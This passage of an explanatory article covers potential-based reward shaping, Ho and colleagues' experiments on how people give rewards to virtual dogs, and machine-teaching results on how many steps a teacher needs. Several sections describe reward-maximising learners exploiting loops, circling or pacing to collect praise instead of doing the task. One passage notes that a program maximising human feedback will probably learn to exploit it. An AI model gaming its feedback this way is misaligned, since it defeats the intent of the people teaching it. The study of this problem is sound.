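Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found a simple way to understand what the scores do. Take two dogs that use Q-learning with α = 0.5. One starts with a table of zeros and gets the shaping rewards. The other gets no shaping rewards, but its table starts with each tile's score in both entries for that tile. Both step from tile 1 to tile 2, where the task itself gives no reward:

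- With shaping: error = 1.2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.2
- With the scores in the table: error = 0 + 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2

Both entries rise by 0.6, one from 0 to 0.6 and the other from −3 to −2.4. Wiewiora proved that the changes stay identical as long as the dogs have the same experiences. On each tile, the gap between the two dogs' entries is the same for both actions, so a dog that only compares its entries, including one that uses the ε-greedy rule, makes the same choices either way.

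Shaping therefore has the same effect as giving the learner an initial estimate of how good each place is, which experience then corrects. If the learner stores its estimates in a table, Wiewiora advises programmers to write the scores directly into it. A dog trainer can't do that and has to convey the same information through rewards. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence does not automatically extend to learners that use neural networks.

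### The ideal scores

Initial value estimates are most useful when they are correct. Klassen notes that if each state's score is its true value under the best policy, every state is worth zero after shaping, which makes learning easy. In the corridor, the true values of tiles 1 to 3 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The step from tile 1 to tile 2 then gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and the step from tile 2 to tile 3 also gives 0. The last step gives −1 from shaping and +1 from the goal, for a total reward of 0. A step back gives −0.17 from tile 2 and −0.19 from tile 3, and bumping into the wall gives −0.08.

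These numbers are the advantages of the actions under the target policy. The immediate reward now shows whether a move was right, so even a learner that ignores future rewards (γ = 0) can learn from it. *PGPO* (2026) applies a related idea to programs that work on a task over many turns. It estimates the potentials from statistics on groups of attempts that share a state, and uses the difference in potential between consecutive states as an advantage signal.

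A trainer who knows the true values has already solved the task, but a rough estimate is often available. In one of the grids that Ng and colleagues used, a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the number of moves still needed from each square by dividing its distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the square's score. They found that distance-based scores can substantially reduce learning time.

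Even perfect scores don't guarantee fast learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true values as scores on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. The program learned quickly when every entry in its table started at zero, but when every entry started at +1 or every entry at −1, it had not settled after 100,000 steps. With a start of +1, every untried action looks better than the correct one, so the program has to try them all. With a start of −1, a wrong action looks good once the program has tried it, because its true value of, say, −0.19 is higher than the −1 of untried actions.

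### Same best policy, different speed

The theorem covers which policy is best in the end, but not how long the learner takes to find it or how it behaves in the meantime. In the corridor with scores of −3, −2 and −1, a new dog may bump into the wall first. The bump earns +0.3, so with α = 0.5 its entry rises to 0.15 while all the others are still zero, and the dog bumps into the wall again. After twenty bumps the entry is 1.92. If the dog then steps forward at random, the entry for stepping forward rises only to 0.6, so the dog goes back to bumping. It will eventually learn to go forward, because in the long run going forward from tile 1 is worth 3.81 and bumping is worth 3.73. But a dog with no shaping could have reached the goal by chance long before then.

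Negative scores can also reward a step away from the goal. In a longer corridor with γ = 0.9, this happens whenever the dog is more than nine tiles from the goal. Ten tiles away, a step back earns 0.9 × (−11) + 10 = 0.1. A step forward earns more, 1.9, but a beginner that has tried only the step back will repeat it.

How much shaping helps also depends on how the trainer measures distance. Straight-line distance often draws a learner towards a barrier rather than the gap in it. On the grid with the lava, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared straight-line distance with the length of the shortest walkable path. Averaged over training, the program succeeded in 84% of tests with path distances, 45% with straight-line distances and 56% with no shaping. Each figure comes from only ten runs. The advantage of path distances over no shaping was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0499), but clearer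 when the program could see less of the grid (p = 0.007). Straight-line scores did not differ significantly from no shaping in either case.

Shaping also made the program die more often early on. In the first 500,000 steps, 22.5% of attempts without shaping ended in the lava, compared with 28.9% when shaping used path distances and 53.3% when it used straight-line distances. To see why, suppose the corridor has a pit beside tile 1 that ends the attempt. Every ending must have a score of zero so that the last term of the telescoping sum vanishes. The step into the pit therefore earns 0 + 3 = 3.00, while a step forward earns only 1.2. Over a whole attempt, the pit is no better than pacing and worse than the goal, but a dog that has just started hasn't learned that. A trainer who must avoid accidents during training needs some other protection.

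A bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, so *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) gives no bound on the slowdown. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a proof that good potentials can help learners that build a model of their environment. Finding the rewards that would teach the policy in the fewest steps is a separate calculation.

### Choosing scores that point the right way from the start

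Müller and Kudenko recommend choosing scores so that the first time a learner tries a move, its entry for that move rises if the move leads to a better state, falls if it leads to a worse one, and does not rise if the learner stands still. If the entries start at zero and the task gives a reward only at the goal, every score must lie between zero and that reward. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 meet these requirements in the corridor. The table compares them with the other two sets and includes the goal's reward of +1.

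| Move | Minus distance (−3, −2, −1) | True values (0.81, 0.9, 1) | Small positive scores (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile 1 to tile 2 | +1.2 | 0 | +0.35 |
| Tile 2 to tile 3 | +1.1 | 0 | +0.31 |
| Tile 3 to goal | +2.0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Tile 2 back to tile 1 | −0.7 | −0.17 | −0.41 |
| Tile 3 back to tile 2 | −0.8 | −0.19 | −0.45 |
| Into the wall behind tile 1 | +0.3 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Tile 1 into a pit | +3.0 | −0.81 | −0.10 |

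In the last column, every step forward earns a positive reward and everything else, including the pit, earns a negative one. All these values would also fall within the range of the slider in the dog game. A step forward earns a positive reward only if the new score is more than 1/γ times the old one, which means at least 11% higher at γ = 0.9, so the scores in a longer corridor must rise steeply enough to meet this condition at every step.

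The evidence for such scores is less encouraging for learners that use neural networks. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested path distances on the grid with the wall, with a program that could see only a small area. It never learned in 3 of 10 runs, whereas it learned in all 10 runs without shaping. In the failed runs, the program looped until time ran out, which earned more in total than reaching the goal if later rewards count in full. They suspected that the cause was the small reward for every step spent far from the goal, like the +0.3 at the wall. So they added a constant to the scores, which turned that reward into a small penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still failed. The cause of the failures is unknown, so a developer should compare any shaping scheme with training without shaping before relying on it.

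### What the trainer has to do

A trainer who uses this method has to give each state the same score every time, however the learner got there and however pleased the trainer is with it. The trainer must also respond to every move, including bad ones. Suppose a trainer with the scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 gives the rewards but leaves out all the punishments, as people often do. The dog then earns 0.35 / 0.19 = 1.84 by pacing between tiles 1 and 2 and only 0.71 by walking straight, so the positive reward cycle returns. To keep the dog walking straight, the trainer has to punish at least 59% of the steps back.

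The γ in the formula has to be the learner's own. If the trainer uses a guess, g, each step earns an extra (g − γ)Φ(s′). When scores are negative and the guess is too low, this extra rewards staying away from the goal. For example, if the trainer uses 0.9 with scores of −3, −2 and −1, but the dog's γ is 0.99, pacing is worth 25.5 and walking straight to the goal is worth 4.2. Guessing high is safer when scores are negative. With g = 1, the reward is the change in distance, +1 for a step forward and −1 for a step back. If scores are positive, however, a guess that is too high rewards the dog for lingering in good places.

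Bahrpeyma explains that trainers can change a state's score during training without losing the guarantee, as long as they subtract, when the learner leaves the state, the score they used when it arrived. Suppose a trainer values tile 2 at 0.5 when the dog arrives, then decides that 0.3 would be fairer. The next reward must still subtract 0.5, and the new score applies from the dog's next visit. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this freedom to keep improving the scores throughout training, guided by a model that processes both images and text.

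## Checking whether people set such rewards

To get a far-sighted dog through the door, a trainer has to make sure that no loop yields more reward than going through it. Few people who train a dog have heard of potentials, but they might set such rewards by instinct. Ho and colleagues tested whether people do this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). They concluded that people mostly use rewards and punishments to tell the learner which actions are correct, and not as incentives.

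### A garden with a loop that pays

The learner is a virtual dog in a garden of nine tiles:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | path | path | house |
| Middle | path | garden | garden |
| Bottom | path (start) | garden | garden |

The teacher wants the dog to go up twice and then right twice, into the house, without stepping on the four garden tiles. After each step, the teacher sets a slider that runs from a mild electric shock (−1) through a scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to a few treats (+1).

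Suppose a teacher praises every correct step, including a step out of the garden, scolds every wrong one and gives treats at the house. An action-signalling dog will learn the route from this. A reward-maximising dog with γ = 0.9 can earn more by walking in a loop than by going straight to the house. From the top middle tile, it can step down into the garden, left onto the path, up, and then right to where it started. Each lap brings three praises and one scolding. Repeating the loop earns 2.88, compared with 2.08 for walking straight to the house.

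Fido's loop, with its four praises and two scoldings, becomes a longer lap of six steps here (up, up, right, down, down, left). Ho and colleagues expected teachers who were sending messages to give a net positive reward for this lap, and made that their main test. A net gain on each lap does not always make circling the dog's better option. At γ = 0.9, circling is worth 2.04, slightly less than going to the house. At γ = 0.99, circling is worth 17, compared with 2.5 for going to the house.

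A teacher who thinks of rewards as incentives should therefore give them only when the learner reaches the house, or punish detours heavily enough to cancel the gain from a lap, but a teacher who thinks of them as messages has no reason to mind if a lap earns a net reward. In a 2015 conference paper, which was their first report on the garden, Ho and colleagues said they chose dogs because people know them well but are unlikely to think they have sophisticated minds. This should make the test harder for the message hypothesis, since people have less reason to send messages to a learner they think can't interpret them.

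### What people pay for each step

The first experiment had 39 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each participant watched 24 dogs of different colours take one step each. The steps covered every possible move in the garden, so each person's rewards formed a complete scheme, from which Ho and colleagues could calculate what a reward-maximising dog would do.

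The rewards for the six-step lap added up to +1.20 on average. This total means little if a dog would weigh the feedback differently from the slider's scale, so Ho and colleagues also asked the participants what a dog would prefer. Thirty-five of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. Even with only two praises after the two scoldings, 25 thought the dog would prefer the feedback, so most participants believed praise outweighs scolding. They split evenly on a shock followed by a biscuit, with 16 on each side and 7 undecided.

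Ho and colleagues then checked five loops: three ways of going back and forth on the path and two laps through the garden. They counted a garden lap only if the participant's own answers implied that a dog would enjoy the feedback on it. Of the 39 participants, 36 rewarded at least one loop. In a separate calculation, the researchers used the slider values as they stood and found that a dog with γ = 0.99 would have gone round in circles under 38 of the 39 schemes. The result was similar for several other discount factors.

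However, the slider mixed shocks and biscuits, which an animal avoids or seeks anyway, with scolding and praise, which are already forms of communication. People might have used one end of the scale as incentives and the middle as messages. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 new participants. Half used a physical scale of shock, tap, nothing, rub and biscuit, and half used a verbal scale from harsh scolding to strong praise. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people gave a net positive reward for a loop, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

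The two groups also gave similar feedback at each step. With only 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. 27 people in the physical group and 22 in the verbal group rewarded a lap through the garden, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But the results show no sign that people switch to incentives when they can offer a biscuit.

### Some teachers judge the step, others the tile

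Participants differed in ways that the average does not show. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people by how similar their feedback was, they found two large groups. The 15 people in one group rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the message hypothesis predicts. The 16 in the other rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, and punished any step onto a garden tile. The remaining eight fell into several smaller groups. In the 2015 paper, Ho and colleagues measured similarity differently and found groups of 17, 17 and 5. They reported that only one person gave feedback in the pattern that suits a reward-maximising learner.

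The table shows the total reward, before discounting, that each type of teacher would give if praise and scolding count 0.5 and treats at the house count 1. The teacher in the first column uses incentives correctly, rewarding only arrival at the house and punishing steps back and steps onto garden tiles.

| What the dog does | Uses incentives | Judges the step | Judges the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
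| Goes straight to the house | +1 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| One step forward on the path, one back | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Four-step lap | −0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| Six-step lap | −1 | +1 | +1 |

If the teacher judges the tile, the dog can collect praise on every step by pacing up and down the path, without entering the garden. At any γ above 0.5, this is worth more than entering the house.

Such a teacher doesn't suit an action-signalling learner either. On the middle tile of the left column, going up and going down both earn praise, so the learner can't tell which is correct. The habit seems common. In the repeat of the experiment, 28 people with the physical scale and 27 with the verbal one rewarded moving in both directions between at least one pair of path tiles, even though one of those directions is always wrong.

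Misunderstanding explains only part of this. Before the task, the participants described in their own words what the dog should learn, and 11 of the 16 tile-judgers mentioned going to the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before the rest of the route, or may have expected the dog to recognise path tiles as a type. People who saw each dog for only one step may also have simply rated where it ended up. The first experiment provides strong evidence that people don't set incentives for a far-sighted learner, but only about two-fifths of the participants clearly did what the message hypothesis predicts.

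### Rewards fade as the dog improves

Real teachers see the same learner repeatedly and may correct their rewards as it improves. In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight "days" of up to six steps each. The dog followed a script and ignored their feedback. It did badly on the first two days, then improved, and walked straight to the house on days 6 and 7. On day 8 it walked the six-step lap. No participant rated the dog as completely unresponsive, and their ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability.

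People still gave the lap on day 8 a net reward of +0.67 on average. The net reward was positive for 24 of the 37 people, a smaller share than in the first experiment. Rewards for the three correct steps before the last one had been falling by about 0.03 a day but were still around 0.65.

Ho and colleagues then ran a longer version with 41 people, in which the dog performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the lap on day 12. This time the reward for the lap averaged only +0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to +0.55), so the true average could well be zero. Rewards for the correct steps had fallen to about 0.43.

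This result fits the message hypothesis least well, because a reward-maximising dog might no longer gain anything from the lap. Ho and colleagues reply that they tested only one loop, and that a teacher who wanted to stop the dog from circling could have made the lap clearly unprofitable. The shorter lap supports their reply. If leaving the garden earned about as much as a correct step on the path, three rewards of 0.43 came to 1.29, which is more than the 1 that a full shock would have taken away.

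The falling rewards also explain the change, even if the teachers made no effort to close the loop. Three steps that each earn 0.22 less reduce the lap's total by 0.66, which is more than the drop from 0.67 to 0.19. The comparison is rough because it is between different groups of people. In the 2015 paper, Ho and colleagues proposed that some teachers were weaning the dog off rewards. A teacher who uses rewards as messages might do this because there is less need to repeat what the dog already knows, while one who uses them as incentives might want the habit to survive without them.

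### Teaching dogs that really learn

In the third experiment, unlike in the earlier ones, the feedback could change what the learner did. Each participant taught one of six learning programs over ten days of at most ten steps each, using five buttons that ranged from a shock to a biscuit. Ho and colleagues ran three such studies with 180 people in each, or 30 per program.

Four of the programs maximised reward. Two used a form of Q-learning that also credits a reward to the steps shortly before it. The other two were model-based, meaning they had a map of the garden and used the teacher's rewards so far to plan the most rewarding route. One program of each kind started with no expectations, and the other was optimistic, expecting high rewards from anything it hadn't tried.

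The remaining two programs were action-signalling learners. One started with all 2,592 possible policies equally likely. The other allowed only the 398 policies that would be best for some labelling of the tiles as good, bad or neutral. This restriction slowed it down in the dog studies because it first treated the path tiles as good in themselves and had to learn that only the house was.

Before involving people, Ho and colleagues checked that the dogs could learn the task in the time available. They simulated 1,000 teachers for each combination of program and teaching method. A simulated teacher that rewarded the dog only for reaching the house and punished it for stepping back or into the garden taught all six programs. One that praised each correct step succeeded mainly with the action-signalling programs. The participants could therefore have used a method that worked on every dog, but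 few seem to have found it.

People taught all six programs to stay on the path most of the time. Those with an action-signalling dog usually also got it to the house, and did so more reliably as the days went on. Those with a reward-maximising dog mostly did not, because the dog circled or paced to collect the rewards for steps along the way. Ho and colleagues counted a day as a success if the dog reached the house in four or six steps, and the action-signalling dogs succeeded significantly more often in all three studies.

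Among the reward-maximising dogs, those that were better at maximising reward did worse at the task. The model-based dogs could plan a loop with a net gain in reward as soon as they had learned the reward for each step, and people had less success with them than with the Q-learning dogs. In the two dog studies, optimistic programs also did worse than programs without expectations. An optimistic dog tries more things, so it is more likely to find the loop. A dog that tries little may keep walking to the house and never discover that it could get more reward.

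In the first of the three studies, the dogs took a random step one time in five, so a participant could easily have mistaken a deliberate detour for an accident. In the second study the dogs never moved at random, but the result was the same. In the third, the learner was a muddy four-year-old called Alex, who had to walk to the bathroom along a wooden floor without stepping on a white carpet. Participants had buttons only for praise and scolding. They again taught the action-signalling versions more successfully.

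### Teachers kept paying for the loop

Participants could watch a reward-maximising dog turn back at the house day after day. A teacher setting incentives should then have reduced the rewards for the earlier steps. People did not reduce these rewards more for reward-maximising learners than for action-signalling ones in any of the three studies. In the first study, they gave the model-based dogs about 0.05 more per step than the Q-learning dogs, although the model-based dogs were the best at exploiting the rewards.

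Rewards fell slightly over the ten days, by between 0.01 and 0.03 a day. If teachers were weaning successful learners off rewards, rewards should have fallen faster for the action-signalling dogs, which were learning the task, than for the dogs that were going round in circles. Ho and colleagues found no detectable difference in any of the studies. Perhaps people simply become less generous over time, although groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest effect of the dog's success.

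### Did the teachers mean to send messages?

A positive reward cycle shows that the feedback fails as an incentive for a far-sighted learner, but the teacher may still have meant it as one. Randløv and Alstrøm meant their rewards as incentives, and their agent still rode its bicycle in circles. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such cycles by mistake. Their participants, who had no such training, may have tried to set incentives and done it badly.

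The third experiment makes a simple mistake less likely, because the participants saw the consequences and kept giving the rewards. But they could see the dog turn back without knowing why. A dog that walks away from the house because doing so leads to more reward looks much like one that hasn't understood the task, and a natural response to a dog that hasn't understood is to praise the correct steps more. The participants had at most 100 steps to work this out.

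Participants may also have meant their rewards as incentives for a short-sighted dog, which learns from the same feedback as a dog that treats rewards as signals about its actions. Ho and colleagues address this by asking participants what dogs prefer. If praise and scolding count equally, only a dog with γ above about 0.79 would accept two scoldings now for four praises later, and 35 of the 39 participants thought a dog would accept. That suggests they didn't think dogs care only about the present. But a person can believe that a dog enjoys four praises more than it minds two scoldings without expecting it to plan a detour through the flowerbeds to get the praise.

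A program that maximises people's feedback over the long run will probably learn to exploit it, whether those people are sending messages, rewarding a short-sighted dog or making a mistake. Which explanation is right therefore matters less to someone building the program than to someone training the teachers. Teachers who have made a mistake need to see how the loop arises, while those who are sending messages would have to start using rewards for a different purpose.

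Ho and colleagues also doubt that the two purposes are fully separate. If rewards were arbitrary signs, a teacher could just as well use a shock to mean "correct" and a biscuit to mean "wrong". Hardly anyone would do that, so the message seems to depend partly on the biscuit being pleasant.

### Where else the result might hold

Participants lost nothing by giving feedback in the garden, including biscuits, and they had to respond to every step, if only by choosing to do nothing. A dog owner with a small bag of treats has a reason to save them for the house, which would also remove the loop. Ho and colleagues did not study teachers who had to give something up to provide feedback.

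Rewards and punishments were also the only way to communicate with the dog. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played ten games each, with one person teaching the other through written messages. The teachers first described what was good or bad in the game to correct specific behaviour, then turned to evaluation as the learners' scores improved. Evaluation appeared in 63% of the games, description in 34% and direct commands in 6%. People in the garden couldn't describe anything to the dog in words, so they may have used rewards for the same purpose. If the dog had understood language, they might have sent fewer of their messages as rewards.

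The participants were also doing a short online job and knew that the dogs and the child were not real. The bonus gave them a reason to take the training seriously, because they believed it depended on how the dog performed on its own. But such a short session can't show what an owner learns over months with the same animal. Ho and colleagues leave open whether parents create loops that their children learn to exploit.

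The result held when the same researchers changed the scale, the learner and the amount of random movement, but they always used the same nine-tile layout, which makes loops easy to create. When Chuang and colleagues had people teach a Q-learning dog on their row of four tiles, the results seemed to suggest the opposite.

### Do people treat punishment as a message?

Evidence from outside the garden comes mostly from research on punishment. Participants in Sarin and colleagues' research expected a harmless punishment with a message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they systematically preferred it. If punishment worked only as an incentive, a harmless one would have no effect. Participants also readily looked for the message in a punishment, and expected the punished person to learn more when the message was easy to infer.

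Mott and Solomon (2025), in *Undoing harm*, compared punishments that aim to hurt a wrongdoer with punishments that aim to undo the damage. People expected the wrongdoer to improve more after the second kind. Their expectations depended on which kind the wrongdoer believed the punishment was, even when that belief was wrong.

Both studies measured what people expect punishment to do, not whether it changes anyone's behaviour. *What people learn from punishment* comes closer to learning, because it measured how a punishment changed observers' own opinions. Observers judged an act more wrong if an authority had punished it, and a harsher punishment had a larger effect. But the effect was much weaker if they were told that the authority didn't particularly care about justice, or if they already had a firm opinion about the act.

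The meaning of praise similarly depends on the teacher. Ho and colleagues cite experiments by Meyer and others in which learners who believed that the teacher knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. A program that simply adds up praise would not account for this.

All this is about how people interpret feedback, whereas the garden experiments are about how they give it. Ho and colleagues do cite some evidence about people who punish. In studies by Gollwitzer and others, people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed they had understood the message.

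But the need to send a message explains only part of why people punish. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by letting the other down, but both do better if they cooperate than if they let each other down. Players punished a partner who had let them down less when they could tell the partner how they felt, but they still punished a good deal. The message that partly replaced the punishment was about the player's feelings, and an action-signalling learner would misinterpret it as information about which move was correct.

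## Teaching in the fewest steps, and how close people come

The garden experiments showed whether people got a dog to the house, but not how fast a perfect teacher could have done it. To judge how efficiently people teach, researchers need to know the best possible result for the same learner and task. Machine teaching, the search for the most efficient way to teach a known learner a chosen target, provides this standard.

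### From examples to rewards

The field started with examples rather than rewards. Suppose a learner knows that every whole number from some threshold upwards counts as "large", and that the threshold lies between 2 and 100. The learner may need dozens of randomly chosen examples to find the threshold. A teacher who knows that the threshold is 38 needs only two examples, one showing that 37 is not large and one showing that 38 is. The teaching dimension, as Goldman and Kearns defined it in 1995, is the size of the smallest set of examples that conveys the target (Liu and Li, 2026, *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*).

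A teacher and a learner could manage with fewer examples if they agreed on a code beforehand, so that the example "38" meant "the threshold is 38". Researchers have therefore defined stricter measures that rule out such collusion. Liu and Li proved that one of these, the no-clash teaching dimension, never exceeds the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a set of rules can fit. Rewards allow the same collusion, since a single number with enough decimal places could encode a whole policy for a learner that knew the code. Research on teaching by reward prevents this by fixing the learner's update rule in advance.

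A teacher can also trade accuracy against effort. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) describes the teacher's problem as minimising the teaching risk, the gap between what the learner ends up with and the target, within a limit on effort. Chuang and colleagues instead accept no error and minimise the number of steps.

### The teacher's own decision problem

A teacher who uses rewards can't plan the whole lesson in advance, because the next useful reward depends on where the dog goes. Chuang and colleagues therefore treat teaching as a control problem, in which the teacher repeatedly observes a changing system and acts on it. Each step goes like this:

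1. The teacher sees which tile the dog was on, which way it went, where it ended up and every entry in its table of action values.
2. The teacher chooses a reward, which can be any number, and pays 1 for the step.
3. The dog updates its table. If right now has a higher entry than left on every tile, teaching ends.
4. Otherwise the dog takes its next step, partly at random.

Teaching in the fewest steps is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the teacher as the learner and the dog as part of the environment. Chuang and colleagues had a deep-learning program practise on simulated dogs. In 1,000 test runs, its best strategy took 11 steps on average to teach the four-tile task. Because the dog starts on tile 4, next to the door, the program first teaches it the wrong thing, to walk away from the door. Once the dog reaches tile 1, the program undoes those lessons and teaches it to go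 right.

Chuang and colleagues also proved that the smallest possible average number of steps is the same for every Q-learning dog, whatever its learning rate α and discount factor γ. The dog chooses by comparing the entries in its Q-table, so only their order matters. After any step, the teacher can pick a reward that moves the entry for that step above or below the entries it is compared with. The teacher can therefore give two different dogs the same preferences, though this may take different rewards. If the dogs' random choices also turn out the same, they take the same path and finish in the same number of steps. The theorem assumes that the dogs start with the same preferences and that the teacher knows their update rule and can give rewards of any size.

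### How large the reward must be

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the reward that a teacher needs, which comes from turning the Q-learning rule round:

reward = (new entry wanted − (1 − α) × old entry) / α − γ × best entry in the next state

Suppose the dog steps right from a tile where the entry for right is 0 and the entry for left is 1. The best entry on the next tile is also 1, and γ = 0.9. The teacher wants to raise the entry for right to 1.1, just above the entry for left. This takes a reward of 1.1 / 0.1 − 0.9 = 10.1 if α = 0.1, but only 1.1 / 0.9 − 0.9 ≈ 0.32 if α = 0.9.

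A trainer whose slider stops at +1 therefore needs only one reward to teach the dog with α = 0.9, but the dog with α = 0.1 has to step right and earn +1 eight times before it values right above left. Until then it prefers left, so it steps right only when it acts at random.

### Four levels of control

Zhang and colleagues worked out how many steps a perfect teacher needs in the worst case, for teachers with different amounts of control over the lesson. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions in each state, and H the number of steps before the learner has to start again. D is the number of steps on the shortest route to the hardest-to-reach state. ε is the probability that the learner doesn't take its preferred action, and p is the probability of the least likely move the environment allows.

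| Level | What the teacher controls | Teaching dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The state, the action, the reward and the next state | S |
| 2 | All of these except the action | S(A − 1) |
| 3 | The reward, and which of the possible next states occurs | Of the order of S·A·H·(1/(1 − ε))^D |
| 4 | Only the reward | Of the order of S·A·H·(1/((1 − ε)p))^D |

A level 1 teacher puts the learner in each state once, makes it take the correct action and gives a reward large enough to rank that action first. At level 2, the learner chooses its own action. If it has four actions in a state and ranks the correct one last, the teacher may have to punish the other three before the correct one comes first. A random choice could find the correct action early, but it could also waste a visit on an action that the teacher has already punished. In the worst case these effects cancel out, and teaching a state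 with A actions takes an average of A − 1 visits, whatever the probability ε of a random choice.

With four tiles and two directions, both of these teachers need at most four steps. But a dog trainer is at level 4 and can't lift the dog onto tile 1, so the dog has to walk there.

### Why distant states are the hard part

Suppose the trainer of the four-tile dog gives only honest feedback, praising every step right and punishing every step left. Once the dog prefers right on tiles 4 and 3, it gets from tile 4 to tile 2 only if two random steps in a row take it left. On average the trainer would need about 4,200 steps to teach the whole policy, even though tile 1 is only three steps from tile 4.

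Zhang and colleagues proved that even a perfect teacher can't always avoid this kind of growth. Their example is an environment shaped like a peacock, with a long neck that leads to a fan of tail states. Only one action moves the learner along the neck. Any other action sends it to a dead end, where it stays until the attempt ends. Every action in the tail also leads to the dead end, so the learner must go through the whole neck again for each lesson in the tail.

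In an environment with a neck of 10 states, a tail of 20, four actions and 30 steps per attempt, a learner that departs from its preferred action one time in ten gets through the neck with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Each visit to the tail therefore takes 2.9 attempts on average. The teacher needs three visits to each of the 20 tail states, which takes 20 × 3 × 2.9 × 30, or about 5,200 steps, compared with 93 for a level 2 teacher. If each move along the neck also fails 20% of the time, the total for a level 4 teacher rises to about 48,000.

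With a perfect teacher, exploration mostly takes the learner away from the teacher's route, and Zhang and colleagues found that a learner that never acts at random has the smallest teaching dimension.

Their own teaching method, NavTeach, handles distance by planning the order of lessons. It finds a shortest route from the start to every state and begins with the states at the far ends of these routes. For each one, it first teaches temporary directions that lead the learner there and then teaches the correct action. In this order, no later route passes through a state where the learner already has its final lesson, so the teacher never has to overwrite that lesson. On the four tiles, the teacher first teaches left on tiles 4, 3 and 2 as temporary directions, then teaches right on tile 1, and then works back towards the door.

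A teacher who can demonstrate the correct action in any state needs only S examples. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found demonstrations efficient for a learner that infers what the person wants. With a budget of five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the person's possible goals more than comparisons between two attempts, corrections or emergency stops did. One demonstration implies that the chosen action is better than all the alternatives, while a comparison implies only that one attempt is better than one other. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the goals most. Even unlimited feedback in a single environment left some goals indistinguishable, so the paper's method first selects several environments that reveal different things about the goal.

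Zhang and colleagues proved that finding the exact minimum number of steps for a particular task, rather than for the worst case, is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. They also left open how many steps a teacher needs if its rewards are limited, for example to a range from 0 to 1, as they are for any trainer who uses a slider.

### How people did on the four tiles

Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 people online to train three dogs each. Each person got one of six learners. Four used Q-learning with α = 0.9 and a γ of 0, 0.1, 0.45 or 0.9. The other two were simplified action-signalling learners. One added up all the feedback it had received for a step, and the other averaged it. Participants had at most 40 steps to train each dog.

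All participants could see the dog's preferences, which a "brain scanner" displayed as arrows above each tile. For about half of them, the arrows also moved with the slider, so they could preview the effect of their feedback. The others saw the effect only after giving feedback. The results cover 749 people and 2,044 dogs.

| Learner | Dogs that learned, with preview | Dogs that learned, without preview | Steps when successful, with preview | Steps when successful, without preview |
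|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 51% | 47% | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% | 21.3 | 22.5 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% | 21.5 | 23.8 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% | 22.0 | 25.2 |
| Action-signalling, adds up | 30% | 33% | 20.6 | 24.3 |
| Action-signalling, averages | 27% | 26% | 21.8 | 21.2 |

At best, people taught about half of their dogs and needed about 21 steps for each. The preview had no detectable effect on how many dogs learned (p = 0.42). It shortened successful training by one to four steps for every learner except the averaging one, but the overall effect on steps was only just statistically significant. People may not have known how to use an accurate one-step forecast in a task that required planning many steps ahead.

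Participants adapted their feedback to the dog's progress. Chuang and colleagues shuffled each participant's feedback for each step among the occasions when the dog took that step, then gave the shuffled feedback to 1,000 simulated dogs. None of them learned the policy.

Chuang and colleagues call the Q-learning dog with γ = 0 and α = 0.9 people's "favorite student". They reason that a perfect teacher could teach all the dogs equally fast, so people should do best with the dog that best matches their expectations of a learner. On this view, people expect a learner to respond to the latest feedback and ignore future rewards. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.1 was tiny, so the results support a low discount factor but not zero in particular.

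### A faster strategy than the benchmark

The best strategy the program found takes 11 steps on average, but a simpler one takes fewer. The trainer punishes every step except a step right from tile 1, which the trainer rewards. Each punishment is just strong enough to make the dog prefer the opposite direction on that tile. To reach tile 1, the dog must have gone left on its last visit to each of the other tiles. The trainer punished those steps, so the dog now prefers right on tiles 2 to 4. Whichever way it then goes from tile 1, the trainer can complete the policy with one more reward or punishment.

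If the dog never acts at random once it has a preference, the number of steps depends only on its first, undecided choices on tiles 4, 3 and 2. Training takes 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 or 13 steps, all equally likely, for an average of 8.5. With the random steps in the game, the average is 8.7. If the dog's return from the door counts as a separate step, the average is 10.3, still below 11.

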